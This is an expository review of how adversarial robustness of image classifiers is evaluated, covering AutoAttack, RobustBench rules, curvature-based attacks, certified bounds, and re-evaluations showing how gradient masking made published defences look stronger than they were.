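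The results also tested more broadly Mądry and colleagues' conjecture that PGD is the strongest first-order attack. AutoAttack lowered the reported accuracy of their own CIFAR-10 network from 47.04% to 44.04%, so PGD had been nearly, but not quite, as strong as possible. Their MNIST network fell from 89.62% to 88.50%, almost entirely because of Square, which left accuracy at 88.56%, while both versions of APGD left it at 90.57%. Square counts as a first-order attack because a first-order adversary may use loss values as well as gradients. On other networks the gap was much wider, and one with a reported accuracy of 66.9% fell to 26.93%. PGD with cross-entropy is therefore not a universal first-order attack, although it comes close on networks trained against it.

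Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defences, not as the ultimate attack. Its components fail on different models. The largest gap between a component and the best attack on the same model was 89 points for APGD with cross-entropy, 70 for Square and 59 for FAB, but less than 12 for APGD with the targeted DLR loss.

### Why RobustBench excludes input refinement

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, built a public ranking of defences on AutoAttack. They run the attack themselves on submitted models and publish the results, so readers can compare defences under the same test. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness? (2021)* described RobustBench as widely recognised and said that, of its rankings, papers most often report the one for CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255.

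A fixed test can be reliable only for models on which its attacks work properly. RobustBench therefore requires that a classifier

- has gradients with respect to the input that are generally not zero;
- gives the same output each time it receives the same input;
- has no optimisation loop in its forward pass.

The third rule excludes input refinement because it runs an optimisation loop during prediction. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues wrote that such loops make backpropagation "very difficult or extremely expensive", and that these defences usually need attacks with hand-designed losses. They preferred a reliable ranking to one open to every defence, and acknowledged that the restrictions could bias the ranking. They promised to relax the rules if reliable standard tests became available, and named test-time adaptation as a possible extension.

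The time an evaluation takes depends on the number of refinement steps. For an image that survives all four attacks, AutoAttack takes about 1,900 gradient steps and 5,000 queries. By the earlier count, a full gradient through a deterministic refinement of 20 plain steps takes 41 times as long as for the static model, and so does a query. Square would therefore slow down by the same factor as APGD, although it computes no gradients. With two refinement steps, the factor would be five, which is hardly prohibitive.

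Reliability is a better reason for the rule. Croce and colleagues examined nine test-time defences in 2022 and found that no single attack worked best on all of them. They noted that AutoAttack was not designed for such defences. But they warned that RobustBench's restrictions might unnecessarily limit the development of robust models.

### The ranking in 2026

AutoAttack was still RobustBench's standard attack in 2026. In May, RobustBench still invited stronger attacks and adaptive evaluations on its package page, and it accepted models with verified robustness. According to the original RobustBench paper, a new standard attack would have to work without tuning and consistently outperform AutoAttack on a wide set of models with similar compute. The same conditions would apply to an attack that uses curvature.

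In April 2026, the leading model on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 ranking at 8/255 was a WideResNet-94-16 from 2024, trained with 300 million additional synthetic images. It had 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% accuracy on clean images. Mądry and colleagues' network ranked 79th of 99 entries, with the same 44.04% robust accuracy that AutoAttack measured in 2020. Judging by their titles and notes, none of the entries refines its input with gradient steps.

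The ranking also lists each model's lowest accuracy in any known evaluation. For 83 of the 99 entries, this equals the AutoAttack figure, and for another 11 it is at most 0.13 points lower. This could mean that AutoAttack is nearly as strong as any known attack on ordinary networks, or that few people have tried to attack the lower-ranked models again.

All five entries with larger gaps involve an unusual component or a combination of networks. Two of them use MeanSparse, an operation added to a trained network to make its internal features sparser. A third MeanSparse network is in RobustBench's CIFAR-100 ranking. All three networks appear to improve with MeanSparse under AutoAttack, but APGD with BPDA lowers their accuracy below that of the original networks.

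| Dataset and original network | Original network | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, APGD with BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

Another of the five entries adds a layer that solves a differential equation, like one of the test-time defences described earlier. The ranking's rule against optimisation loops therefore does not exclude every iterative procedure. AutoAttack measured 71.28% accuracy for this entry, but adversarial images made against the original network, without the added layer, reduced it to 64.20%. The original network alone has 66.56%. As with MeanSparse, the stronger evaluation needed only first-order attacks that took account of the added component.

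### Is one attack worst everywhere?

Sheatsley, Pauley and colleagues (2022) observed in *The Space of Adversarial Strategies* that evaluators were converging on a small set of fixed attacks. To test whether any attack is always the strongest, they split eight known attacks into interchangeable parts. Each attack combines one of four losses, one of three ways of using the Jacobian to weight input features, one of three norms and one of four optimisers, with a random start and a change of variables each switched on or off. This gives $4 \times 3 \times 3 \times 4 \times 2 \times 2 = 576$ attacks, of which 568 were new.

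Sheatsley and colleagues compared each attack with a theoretical one, the Pareto Ensemble Attack, which matches the best available attack at each budget. For example, if attack A leaves 40% accuracy at a small budget and 20% at a large one, while attack B leaves 50% and 10%, the ensemble leaves 40% and 10%. They ranked the attacks by the area between each attack's accuracy curve and the ensemble's. Their budgets included computation as well as perturbation size, which counts against attacks that need the network's full Jacobian.

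Across seven datasets and three threat models, Sheatsley and colleagues found that the ranking of attacks depended on the type of data, the attacker's constraints and whether the network had had adversarial training. The benefit of a single part of an attack, such as a particular loss, also depended on the parts combined with it. They therefore recommended that evaluators match their attacks to the setting and try more than the few standard ones.

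This finding counts against PGD as a universal adversary, but AutoAttack could still be close to the strongest known attack on adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, because how well an attack performs can depend on the setting. The study can't show whether using curvature would help, because all 576 attacks build their steps from first derivatives.

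## Do attacks that use curvature find more adversarial examples?

Curvature-using attacks choose their steps with second derivatives of their own attack loss. Most published tests give little evidence that they find more adversarial examples than strong first-order attacks. Where curvature seemed to help a lot, the baseline was usually weak or the gain had another likely cause. One 2022 paper reports small gains over AutoAttack, but its results contain irregularities. Bounds on curvature are more clearly useful for proving that no adversarial example lies within a given distance.

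### When the quadratic part matters

Write $a = \nabla\ell(x)$ for the gradient of the attack loss and $H_\ell$ for its Hessian. For a small perturbation $\delta$,

$$\ell(x+\delta) \approx \ell(x) + a^\top\delta + \tfrac12\,\delta^\top H_\ell\,\delta.$$

Suppose the budget limits the Euclidean length of $\delta$ to $\rho$, and the largest eigenvalue of $H_\ell$ is $\lambda > 0$. The linear part can then raise the loss by at most $\rho\|a\|$ and the quadratic part by at most $\tfrac12\lambda\rho^2$. These bounds are equal at $\rho = 2\|a\|/\lambda$, so the quadratic part matters most where the gradient is almost zero but the curvature is not. For example, if $\|a\| = 0.01$, $\lambda = 2$ and $\rho = 0.5$, following the gradient raises the linear part by 0.005, while following the direction of greatest curvature can raise the quadratic part by 0.25.

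A small gradient alone doesn't create this situation. When a ReLU network is very confident, the cross-entropy has a tiny gradient, but its curvature shrinks too, as shown earlier. The attacker then needs a different loss, such as the one based on logit differences in AutoAttack. There is also little left to gain on networks with a nearly linear loss, because the local linearity bound applies to every attack, including those that use curvature.

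### Choosing a direction

If the gradient is exactly zero, the best step of a given Euclidean length lies along the leading eigenvector of the Hessian $H_\ell$, in either direction. An attacker can find this eigenvector by power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a random vector by $H_\ell$ and rescales it each time. The component along the leading eigenvector grows fastest and soon dominates.

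If the gradient isn't zero, some attacks use the Newton direction $H_\ell^{-1}a$. Newton's method was designed to find a point where the gradient vanishes, by stepping along $-H_\ell^{-1}a$. When every curvature is positive, that point is a minimum, so the attacker reverses the sign to move away from it. This raises the loss at first, but it isn't the best use of a limited budget. The inverse shrinks directions of high curvature, which are the ones where the loss accelerates upwards. The step that maximises the quadratic approximation within the budget does the opposite. When it uses the whole budget, it usually has the form

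$$\delta = (\mu I - H_\ell)^{-1}a,$$

where $\mu$ is larger than every eigenvalue of $H_\ell$ and gives $\delta$ the length $\rho$.

For example, let $a = (1, 1)$, let the curvatures along the two axes be 4 and 1, and let $\rho = 1$.

| Direction | Step of length 1 | Rise in the quadratic approximation |
|---|---|---|
| Newton direction, $H_\ell^{-1}a$ | (0.24, 0.97) | 1.80 |
| Gradient | (0.71, 0.71) | 2.66 |
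| Best step | (0.97, 0.25) | 3.12 |

Here the Newton direction does worse than the plain gradient even though the quadratic approximation is exact.

For a ReLU network, the formula for the Hessian implies that a Newton step lowers the true class's logit by $1/p_y$ relative to every other logit, where $p_y$ is the true class's probability, provided the gradients of the logit differences are linearly independent. The step therefore raises all the wrong classes equally relative to the true class, including very unlikely ones, although the attacker needs only one of them to overtake it. With two classes, the Newton direction is the same as the gradient's.

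### Newton steps on MNIST and CIFAR-10

*Hessian-based Analysis of Large Batch Training and Robustness to Adversaries* tests this kind of attack on two small convolutional networks. The researchers approximated $H_\ell^{-1}a$ with the conjugate gradient method, then either took the sign of each entry or scaled the vector to a fixed Euclidean length. The maximum-norm budget was 0.1 on MNIST and 0.02 on CIFAR-10, and the Euclidean budget was 2.8 on MNIST and 1.2 on CIFAR-10.

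| Attack | Accuracy left, MNIST | Accuracy left, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.32% | 79.46% |
| Maximum norm, one gradient step | 60.37% | 15.25% |
| Maximum norm, ten gradient steps | 77.27% | 4.46% |
| Maximum norm, Newton direction | 82.04% | 29.64% |
| Euclidean, one gradient step | 14.32% | 12.37% |
| Euclidean, Newton direction | 33.21% | 22.93% |

On both datasets, the Newton direction left the model more accurate than a single gradient step in the same norm did, despite taking several Hessian-vector products to compute. An appendix to the paper nevertheless describes the second-order attacks as doing well on MNIST. The gradient baseline wasn't strong either, since ten steps on MNIST were 17 points less effective than one, which suggests the iterative attack was badly configured.

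The researchers suggest two reasons for the weak results on CIFAR-10. The first is that the input Hessian has low rank, which causes numerical problems for the solver. In exact arithmetic, low rank would do no harm, because the gradient lies in the space where the Hessian acts. With rounding, small errors fall outside that space, and dividing them by eigenvalues close to zero magnifies them. The second is that the best attack moves the image towards the decision boundary instead of simply maximising the loss. The effect of the Newton direction on the logits supports this second reason, and a more accurate solver wouldn't fix that problem.

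Training on these perturbations was also less useful. The test images were made by running the ten-step gradient attack against the original CIFAR-10 network. A network retrained with signed Newton steps classified 43.95% of them correctly, compared with 63.88% for one retrained with ten-step gradient attacks.

### A large gain that noise may explain

The largest reported advantage over PGD is in *On Norm-Agnostic Robustness of Adversarial Training* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2019). They argue that adversarial training can flatten the loss around each image without making the network robust. PGD then has almost no gradient to follow, so they propose moving the image along the leading eigenvector of the Hessian.

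They justify assuming that the gradient vanishes by describing the solution of adversarial training as a saddle point, where the perturbed image maximises the loss. But if that maximum lies inside the perturbation budget, no direction has positive curvature, so moving along the eigenvector can't raise the loss either. The attack needs a point where the gradient vanishes but the loss curves upwards in at least one direction.

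To approximate the eigenvector, they begin with one round of power iteration. Near a point with zero gradient, $\nabla\ell(x+d) \approx H_\ell d$, so an ordinary gradient at a randomly shifted image $x+d$ gives the Hessian times the random shift. To reduce the variance, they then average over Gaussian shifts:

$$\mathbb{E}_d\big[\nabla\ell(x+d)\big] \approx \nabla\ell(x) + H_\ell\,\mathbb{E}[d] = \nabla\ell(x).$$

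The shifts have mean zero, so averaging cancels the curvature term that Li and colleagues wanted. This leaves the gradient of the loss smoothed with Gaussian noise, so the method is a first-order attack on a smoothed loss. With only a few draws, the average still contains some of the random vector $H_\ell d$, but more draws remove it. Li and colleagues themselves describe the noise as helping the attack leave local maxima.

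The experiments tested the attack on MNIST, using a network with two convolutional layers and perturbation budgets of 0.3 in the maximum norm and 4.0 in Euclidean distance. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that also penalises differences between the predictions for clean and perturbed images. Ensemble adversarial training adds adversarial images made on other networks to the training data.

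| Training method | Norm in training | Norm in attack | Accuracy left by PGD | Accuracy left by the noise-averaged attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | Maximum | Euclidean | 92.8% | 0.0% |
| TRADES | Maximum | Euclidean | 91.7% | 3.2% |
| PGD | Both | Euclidean | 73.2% | 18.3% |
| TRADES | Euclidean | Euclidean | 91.7% | 81.7% |
| PGD | Maximum | Maximum | 92.5% | 91.3% |
| PGD | Euclidean | Euclidean | 97.0% | 96.6% |
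| Ensemble | Maximum | Euclidean | 65.3% | 65.8% |

The two nearly complete failures occurred when the attack used a different norm from training. In that setting, PGD had already overstated the robustness of Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, so it was a poor baseline in the cases with the largest gains. When the norms matched, the new attack gained 0.4 to 1.2 points on the PGD-trained networks and ten points on the Euclidean TRADES network, but nothing on the ensemble-trained network in the last row.

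The paper's experimental section doesn't state how many steps, restarts or noise draws either attack used. Each extra draw requires another gradient, so with 20 draws per step the new attack would take about 20 times as much computation as PGD. The attacks may also differ in step size. As written, the paper's PGD formula moves the image in proportion to the raw gradient, so PGD would barely move on a flat loss, while the new attack rescales every step to a fixed length. The PGD formula may be a misprint, since the paper's formula for the fast gradient sign method also lacks its sign operation.

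Li and colleagues report no comparable gains on CIFAR-10. They suggest that training struggles to flatten the loss so completely there because the data has more dimensions. The MNIST results show that random noise can help an attacker escape a flat region, but testing whether curvature helps would require comparing the attack with PGD given the same noise and number of gradients.

### An attack that claims to beat AutoAttack

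*Hessian-Free Second-Order Adversarial Examples for Adversarial Learning* compares an attack that uses curvature with both PGD and AutoAttack. At each step, the attack approximates $H_\ell^{-1}a$ by a combination of $a$, $H_\ell a$, $H_\ell^2a$ and so on, chosen so that its product with the Hessian is as close as possible to $a$. The researchers tested networks trained in six ways on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255 and a 20-step PGD baseline. SOAR and SCORPIO add training penalties based on second-order approximations of the loss, STN trains on images from an earlier second-order attack, and SOAT trains on images from the new attack.

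| Training | ResNet-18, PGD | ResNet-18, AutoAttack | ResNet-18, new attack | WideResNet, AutoAttack | WideResNet, new attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 42.86% | 40.59% | 38.19% | 42.62% | 39.14% |
| TRADES | 45.38% | 41.34% | 40.26% | 43.70% | 41.21% |
| STN | 52.34% | 38.00% | 37.98% | 38.95% | 38.02% |
| SCORPIO | 49.56% | 39.27% | 38.75% | 41.28% | 40.11% |
| SOAR | 56.06% | 19.66% | 35.45% | 20.41% | 39.35% |
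| SOAT | 54.72% | 45.98% | 49.27% | 47.53% | 51.46% |

With the first four training methods, the new attack left 0.02 to 3.48 points less accuracy than AutoAttack. With SOAR, it left 16 to 19 points more accuracy than AutoAttack. The paper suggests that SOAR may overfit to attacks with a particular loss. AutoAttack uses more than one loss, and this result suggests that curvature can't make up for an unsuitable loss. The new attack was also weaker than AutoAttack on the SOAT networks, which had been trained against it. An evaluator who used the new attack instead of AutoAttack would have overestimated the robustness of four of these twelve networks.

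The new attack uses far more computation than PGD in the paper's comparison. At the accuracy the paper recommends, each step on a CIFAR-10 image needs 65 to 117 Hessian products, each taking about as long as one gradient evaluation. The paper reports competitive results in fewer than four steps. Four steps would take 260 to 468 gradient evaluations, 13 to 23 times as many as 20-step PGD. AutoAttack would take about four to seven times as many gradient steps as that on an image that survives, plus its queries. If the reported gains are real, they would be impressive for a method that uses so much less computation than AutoAttack.

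Two irregularities give reason to doubt these results. For the ResNet-18 trained with SOAR, the MNIST and CIFAR-10 results contain the same clean accuracy, 87.95%, and the same accuracy under PGD, 56.06%. The MNIST results also show a single gradient step of 8/255 reducing an ordinary ResNet-18 to 0.07% accuracy, while the small MNIST network in the previous experiment kept 60.37% under a step more than three times as large. These irregularities don't show that the CIFAR-10 comparison is wrong, but differences of one to three points would need independent replication before anyone could rely on them.

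The 65 or more Hessian products are another reason for doubt. The Hessian of a ten-class ReLU network has such low rank that an exact solver should need only about nine. The paper estimates these products with finite differences and recommends a step of at most $10^{-5}$. Along a unit vector spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, a step of $10^{-5}$ changes each colour value by about $1.8\times10^{-7}$, only three times the spacing between neighbouring 32-bit numbers just below 1. Unless the researchers used higher precision, rounding would have turned part of the step into noise and distorted the products. Kinks between the two images used in a finite difference could also add to the number of products. The paper has no control that replaces the Hessian products with random vectors.

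The attack gained most on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, where it left a PGD-trained ResNet-18 with 40.31% accuracy, compared with 48.66% for AutoAttack and 55.37% for PGD. At the recommended accuracy, one step on an image from this subset needs 746 to 1,324 products, so four steps take roughly as much computation as AutoAttack. The paper doesn't report how AutoAttack performs with extra steps or restarts, or how many images survive both attacks.

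The paper also claims to prove that its attack is superior to PGD. Its argument bounds the difference between the loss at the attack's perturbation and the loss at the best one. But the bound requires only that both perturbations be within the budget, so it would also hold for any random perturbation within the budget.

### Adding the Hessian to an otherwise similar attack

Torop and colleagues provide a better test of curvature itself because they compare attacks with and without a Hessian. Each attack makes a single perturbation that lowers the probability of the predicted class. The first-order attacks follow the network's gradient, either raw or averaged over Gaussian noise. The second-order attack adds SmoothHess, the Hessian of the noise-averaged output, and exactly solves the resulting quadratic problem under a limit on the perturbation's Euclidean norm. Unlike the Newton direction,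 this solution doesn't shrink the step along the most useful directions.

The table shows the share of images that kept their original label, for an ordinary ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

| Euclidean budget | Plain gradient | Smoothed gradient | Smoothed gradient and Hessian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 69.0% | 65.0% | 62.5% |
| 0.2 | 51.5% | 42.0% | 38.5% |
| 0.3 | 41.0% | 27.5% | 26.5% |
| 0.4 | 34.0% | 17.0% | 15.0% |
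| 1.0 | 21.5% | 0.0% | 4.5% |

Smoothing the gradient lowered the figure by 4 to 21.5 points. Adding the Hessian lowered it by another 1 to 3.5 points at the four smaller budgets and raised it by 4.5 points at the largest. Torop and colleagues suggest that the network behaves too erratically over the larger distance for a quadratic to describe it. The percentages are all multiples of 0.5, which suggests a test set of 200 images, so 3.5 points would be seven images. On MNIST and a set of clothing images, the Hessian's gain over the smoothed gradient was at most 2.5 points.

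Curvature helped the attack more when each ReLU in the network was replaced with softplus, which is smooth. At a budget of 0.4, adding the Hessian lowered accuracy under attack from 29.5% to 23.5%. But the noise-averaged gradient lowered it to 17.0% without a Hessian.

The noisy gradients used to estimate SmoothHess also give the smoothed gradient, so with the same number of samples the Hessian needs no extra gradients, only $n^2$ arithmetic operations per sample, where $n$ is the number of colour values. However, an attacker could use the same gradients for many PGD steps, and this comparison includes neither PGD nor AutoAttack. It shows that curvature can improve one step on an undefended network, but not that it improves an attack that recomputes the gradient after each of many steps.

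### Uses of curvature in 2026

Recent work mostly uses curvature for other purposes. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) uses it to set the step size in single-step adversarial training. This kind of training can fail suddenly, leaving a network that resists the single-step attack but has almost no accuracy under PGD. The network's loss becomes highly curved, so one step of fixed size can pass over adversarial examples that lie between its start and end.

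Their method compares the slope of the loss along the sign direction at the start and end of the step. Let $\alpha_0$ be a reference step size and $v$ the final slope as a fraction of the initial one. If the loss is quadratic and the step had size $\alpha_0$, the loss is highest at

$$\alpha^* = \frac{\alpha_0}{1-v}.$$

If the slope falls to 60% of its initial value, the best step is 2.5 times as long as the reference step. In practice, the method uses a running average of $v$, caps the result and draws the step for each colour value at random between zero and $\alpha^*$. Training already computes both gradients, so the curvature estimate takes almost no extra time. Teymourian and colleagues avoid explicit second-order methods because they think Hessians require too much computation at scale. Even Hessian-vector products would add the work of a few gradients per batch, and single-step training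 would lose much of the speed that makes it attractive.

*Revisiting Zeroth-Order Hessian Approximation* (2026) includes an attack that estimates curvature from the model's outputs alone. The paper tests the attack on a two-layer convolutional network on MNIST, with three queries per iteration, so the results are weak evidence about white-box attacks on modern robust networks. *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) studies curvature in activation functions and measures robustness with AutoAttack. None of these three papers shows an attack that uses curvature beating strong first-order attacks with the same amount of computation.

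### Proving robustness with a curvature bound

A certificate guarantees that no perturbation within a given distance can change the label, which a failed attack cannot do. *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* (Singla and Feizi, 2020) derives certificates from a bound on the network's curvature.

Let $f(x)$ be the true class's logit minus that of one wrong class, so that the wrong class overtakes when $f$ falls below zero. Suppose no eigenvalue of the Hessian of $f$ is below $-K$ at any input. Then a perturbation of length $r$ can't lower $f$ faster than a parabola allows:

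$$f(x_0+\delta) \;\ge\; f(x_0) - r\,\|\nabla f(x_0)\| - \tfrac12Kr^2.$$

The wrong class can't overtake the correct one while the right side is positive. With $f(x_0) = 2$ and a gradient of length 3, a curvature bound of 2 certifies a radius of 0.56, and a bound of 200 certifies only 0.13. Using the gradient alone gives 0.67, but without a guarantee, because the loss could bend downwards just beyond the image. To certify the label against every wrong class, the evaluator repeats the calculation for each one and takes the smallest radius.

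Singla and Feizi can often certify more than this simple formula because they also use the network's actual values away from $x_0$. They use the same idea to find a provably worst perturbation of length at most $\rho$, by minimising

$$f(x) + \frac{\mu}{2}\big(\|x-x_0\|^2-\rho^2\big), \qquad \mu \ge K.$$

The added term curves upwards at least as strongly as $f$ can curve downwards, so the whole expression is convex and any local minimum is global. If the minimum lies exactly at distance $\rho$, no allowed perturbation gives a lower value of $f$. This is because the added term is zero at that distance and at most zero inside it, so a perturbation with a lower $f$ would also lower the whole expression. Gradient descent can solve a convex problem like this, so the attacker uses the curvature bound to prove that the result is the worst case but doesn't need the Hessian to choose the steps.

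The bound depends on the network's weights and on the largest slope and second derivative of its activation function. For networks with three or more layers, the bound multiplies the norms of the weight matrices, so it becomes much too large as depth increases. Training therefore includes a penalty on the bound. The MNIST tests used fully connected networks with sigmoid activations and a Euclidean budget of 0.5.

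| Layers | Penalty on curvature | Clean accuracy | Provably worst perturbation found | Provably closest adversarial example found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No | 98.77% | 5.05% | 2.24% |
| 2 | Yes | 98.30% | 100% | 44.17% |
| 3 | No | 98.52% | 0% | 0.12% |
| 3 | Yes | 97.60% | 100% | 22.59% |
| 4 | No | 98.22% | 0% | 0.01% |
| 4 | Yes | 95.24% | 100% | 19.53% |

In a separate test at a budget of 1.58, they combined the penalty with training on perturbations from their own attack. Their softplus networks with two, three and four layers had certified accuracy of 69.79%, 57.78% and 53.19%. The best comparison methods, which bound the range of values each unit can take, certified about 45% at each depth. Unlike accuracy under an attack, certified accuracy is a lower bound on true robust accuracy.

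These guarantees hold for small networks in Euclidean distance, and the main method doesn't apply to ReLU networks because ReLU has a kink. Singla and Feizi leave CIFAR-10 out of their main comparison because shallow fully connected networks perform poorly on it. For a refinement defence that uses plain gradient steps, the evaluator would also have to bound the curvature of the full defence, and that curvature contains third derivatives of the refinement loss. No finite curvature bound can cover the full defence if it uses sign steps, because the refined image jumps.

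## When do first-order attacks overstate robustness, and what exposes it?

First-order attacks overstate robustness when the gradient poorly predicts the loss a short distance away, when the attack loss doesn't match the attacker's goal, or when the search stops too early. Between 2018 and 2020, three research groups re-examined more than twenty published defences and found examples of each problem. They broke most of these defences with more useful gradients, better losses and longer searches, without using curvature.

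### How a defence masks its gradients

Gradient masking occurs when a defence still has adversarial examples but its gradients don't lead an attacker to them. It has several common sources:

- **Zero gradients.** If a defence rounds colour values to a few levels, a tiny change in the image usually changes nothing, so the derivative is zero.
- **Saturated losses.** When the classifier is almost certain, the cross-entropy is close to zero and its gradient may round to zero.
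- **Discontinuities.** If the output jumps as the image moves, the gradient describes only the small region before the next jump.
- **Randomness.** The gradient changes from one random draw to the next.

Gradients can also vanish or explode over many refinement steps. Athalye and colleagues use the term "obfuscated gradients" for gradient masking that comes from a defence's design rather than from what a network learns in training.

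A network with masked gradients can still be easy to attack. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an undefended network whose final scores are rounded very finely. Suppose the scores are rounded to the nearest 0.001 and the unrounded score has a slope of 2. The gradient is zero almost everywhere, but moving the image by 0.01 changes the score by 0.02, or twenty rounding steps, so an attacker can recover the slope by comparing two scores.

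Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, use this idea in an attack called SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation). It draws a vector $v$ whose entries are randomly $+1$ or $-1$, moves every colour value by a small distance $r$ in both directions, and estimates the gradient of the attack loss $\ell$ as

$$\hat g = \frac{\ell(x+rv)-\ell(x-rv)}{2r}\,v.$$

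The attacker averages many such estimates and then takes an ordinary step. Because the two images are a finite distance apart, each estimate includes any jumps between them. Like Square, SPSA still counts as a first-order attack.

### Finding a usable gradient

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at the 2018 ICLR machine learning conference and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Their attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partly. The remaining two defences, both forms of adversarial training, withstood attack as well as their designers had claimed.

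One of the broken defences, thermometer encoding, replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. Athalye and colleagues kept this encoding on the forward pass and used a differentiable approximation of it on the backward pass. At a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255), accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 50% to 0%.

Two other defences relied on randomness. Stochastic activation pruning, which randomly switches off parts of the network, was originally tested with a single gradient step. Averaging the gradient over ten random draws at each step reduced its accuracy to 0%. Another defence, which randomly resizes and pads the image, was originally tested with attacks on a small fixed set of random patterns. The paper called a broader attack "computationally impossible", but Athalye and colleagues carried one out with EOT and reduced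 accuracy from 32.8% to 0.0%.

Athalye and colleagues also proposed a way to avoid differentiating through an optimisation loop. The attacker looks for a differentiable function $h$ whose outputs the refinement $R$ leaves unchanged, so that $R(h(u)) = h(u)$ for every $u$. On these images, the full defence is $f(h(u))$, and the attacker can search over $u$ without a Hessian. For a plain refinement step, these are the images where the gradient of the refinement loss is zero, and a function that produces them may be hard to find. Defense-GAN's generator seemed to be such a function. They found adversarial images among the generator's outputs, but the defence's imperfect search altered these images. They had to use BPDA instead, which is why they only partly broke this defence.

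Uesato and colleagues tested some of the same defences with different attacks. SPSA reduced accuracy from 15% to 0% for JPEG compression on ImageNet, and from 75% to 10% for their gradient-based version of PixelDefend on CIFAR-10. Ordinary PGD was enough to break a denoising network that had won a 2017 competition in which attackers had no access to the defence. Its designers had tested it on adversarial images made against the undefended classifier, and in a reproduction of that test it kept 75% accuracy. Backpropagating through the denoiser and classifier together reduced this to 0%.

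### Changing the loss and searching longer

Tramèr and colleagues used existing methods to break all 13 of the defences they chose from leading conferences, even though nearly all the designers had tried attacks tailored to their own defence. The table shows seven of the results on CIFAR-10. The budget was about 8/255, except for the diverse ensemble, where it was 0.01.

| Defence | Earlier accuracy | Accuracy after re-evaluation | Main change to the attack |
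|---|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all, with adversarial training | 50.0% | 0.16% | Gradient averaged over a wide region |
| Mixup inference | About 57% | 43.9% | Backpropagation through the whole defence |
| ME-Net, with adversarial training | 50% | 32% | Gradient averaged over 40 random draws |
| Error-correcting codes | 57% | Under 5% | Numerically stable gradient, new loss and restarts |
| Max-Mahalanobis centre loss | 24% | Under 0.5% | New loss |
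| Asymmetrical adversarial training, generative version | 55% | 37% | New loss |
| Diverse ensemble | 48.4% | 0% | Larger and more numerous steps, restarts and a second attack |

k-winners-take-all keeps only the largest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A small change in the image can change which activations survive, so the loss jumps. Tramèr and colleagues describe their attack as estimating gradients from finite differences, but their printed formula averages ordinary gradients at 20,000 noisy images. Differences in the loss would include the jumps, while an average of gradients would miss them. The formula may therefore contain a mistake, and we can't be sure which version produced the result.

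A better gradient doesn't help if the attack maximises the wrong loss. Asymmetrical adversarial training uses one detector per class, and its generative version predicts the class whose detector gives the highest score. The original attack raised the highest score among the wrong classes, but this can raise every other score equally and leave the prediction unchanged. Tramèr and colleagues instead raised each wrong class's score in turn, relative to all the others. They call a loss consistent if raising it always makes the attack stronger.

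The wrong loss can also make EOT ineffective. A detector from Roth and colleagues (2019) rejects images whose scores change too much when it adds noise. PGD makes the classifier unusually confident in the wrong class, which the detector detects even if the attacker averages over the noise. Tramèr and colleagues changed the attack's goal to matching the scores of an unaltered image from another class. With EOT, this attack fooled the classifier every time and the detector caught none of the images. Its designers had reported a 71.4% detection rate.

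Tuning PGD removed most of the diverse ensemble's apparent robustness. Its designers had run PGD for ten steps, which left 48% accuracy. Tripling the step size reduced this to 26%, and increasing the number of steps to 50 and then 250 reduced it to 20% and then 10%. Three restarts brought it to 7%, after which PGD made little progress. Tramèr and colleagues then used an attack that starts from a misclassified image far from the original and moves along the decision boundary towards it. Repeating this attack reduced accuracy to 0%.

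One of the 13 defences, Hu and colleagues' detector (2019), raises the same difficulty as input refinement. It runs an attack on every incoming image and rejects the image if the attack takes too many steps. The designers' own attack on the detector included two loss terms measured after a gradient step on the image. An exact derivative of those terms would contain second derivatives of the network, and the designers used BPDA instead. Tramèr and colleagues dropped both terms. They used PGD to make an adversarial image that the network misclassified with high confidence, then searched along the line between it and the original for a point that passed the detector's tests.

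### Overestimates on ordinary networks

Attacks can also fail on networks that have no special defence. *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (Lee and Chandrakasan, 2020) identifies three causes and proposes a remedy for each.

The most damaging cause of overstated robustness was a cross-entropy loss so close to zero that its gradient became unreliable. The remedy is to compute the loss for the second most likely class instead of the true one, and move the image towards that class. On one small CIFAR-10 network with a budget of 4/255, this reduced accuracy under PGD from 6.26% to 0.10%.

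Another cause is that the attack's own step changes which parts of the network are active. On a similar network, a single step of 8/255 switched 7.73% of the ReLUs on or off and changed the selected value in 20.60% of the max-pooling windows, each of which passes on only its largest input. Lee and Chandrakasan replaced both operations with smooth versions on the backward pass, which takes account of nearby kinks without computing second derivatives. This usually changed accuracy under PGD by less than a point, but it lowered one network's accuracy under the fast gradient sign method from 49.74% to 39.69%.

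The third cause is that some networks need more attack steps. Lee and Chandrakasan trained a WideResNet on CIFAR-10 with a steadily increasing penalty on large weights. After five PGD steps within a Euclidean budget of 0.5, this network kept 7.11% accuracy, compared with 0.12% for the same architecture trained without the penalty.

Their remedy for this third problem uses approximate curvature to choose where PGD starts. One version uses the difference between two gradients to multiply a random vector by the Hessian once, then starts in the resulting direction. The other uses BFGS, which approximates the inverse Hessian from changes in the gradient. Still limited to five gradients in total, attacks with these starts left 4.82% and 3.60% accuracy, respectively. Ordinary PGD with 100 steps left less than 0.1%. Curvature therefore made a very short attack more efficient, but an attacker with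 enough compute for 100 steps didn't need it.

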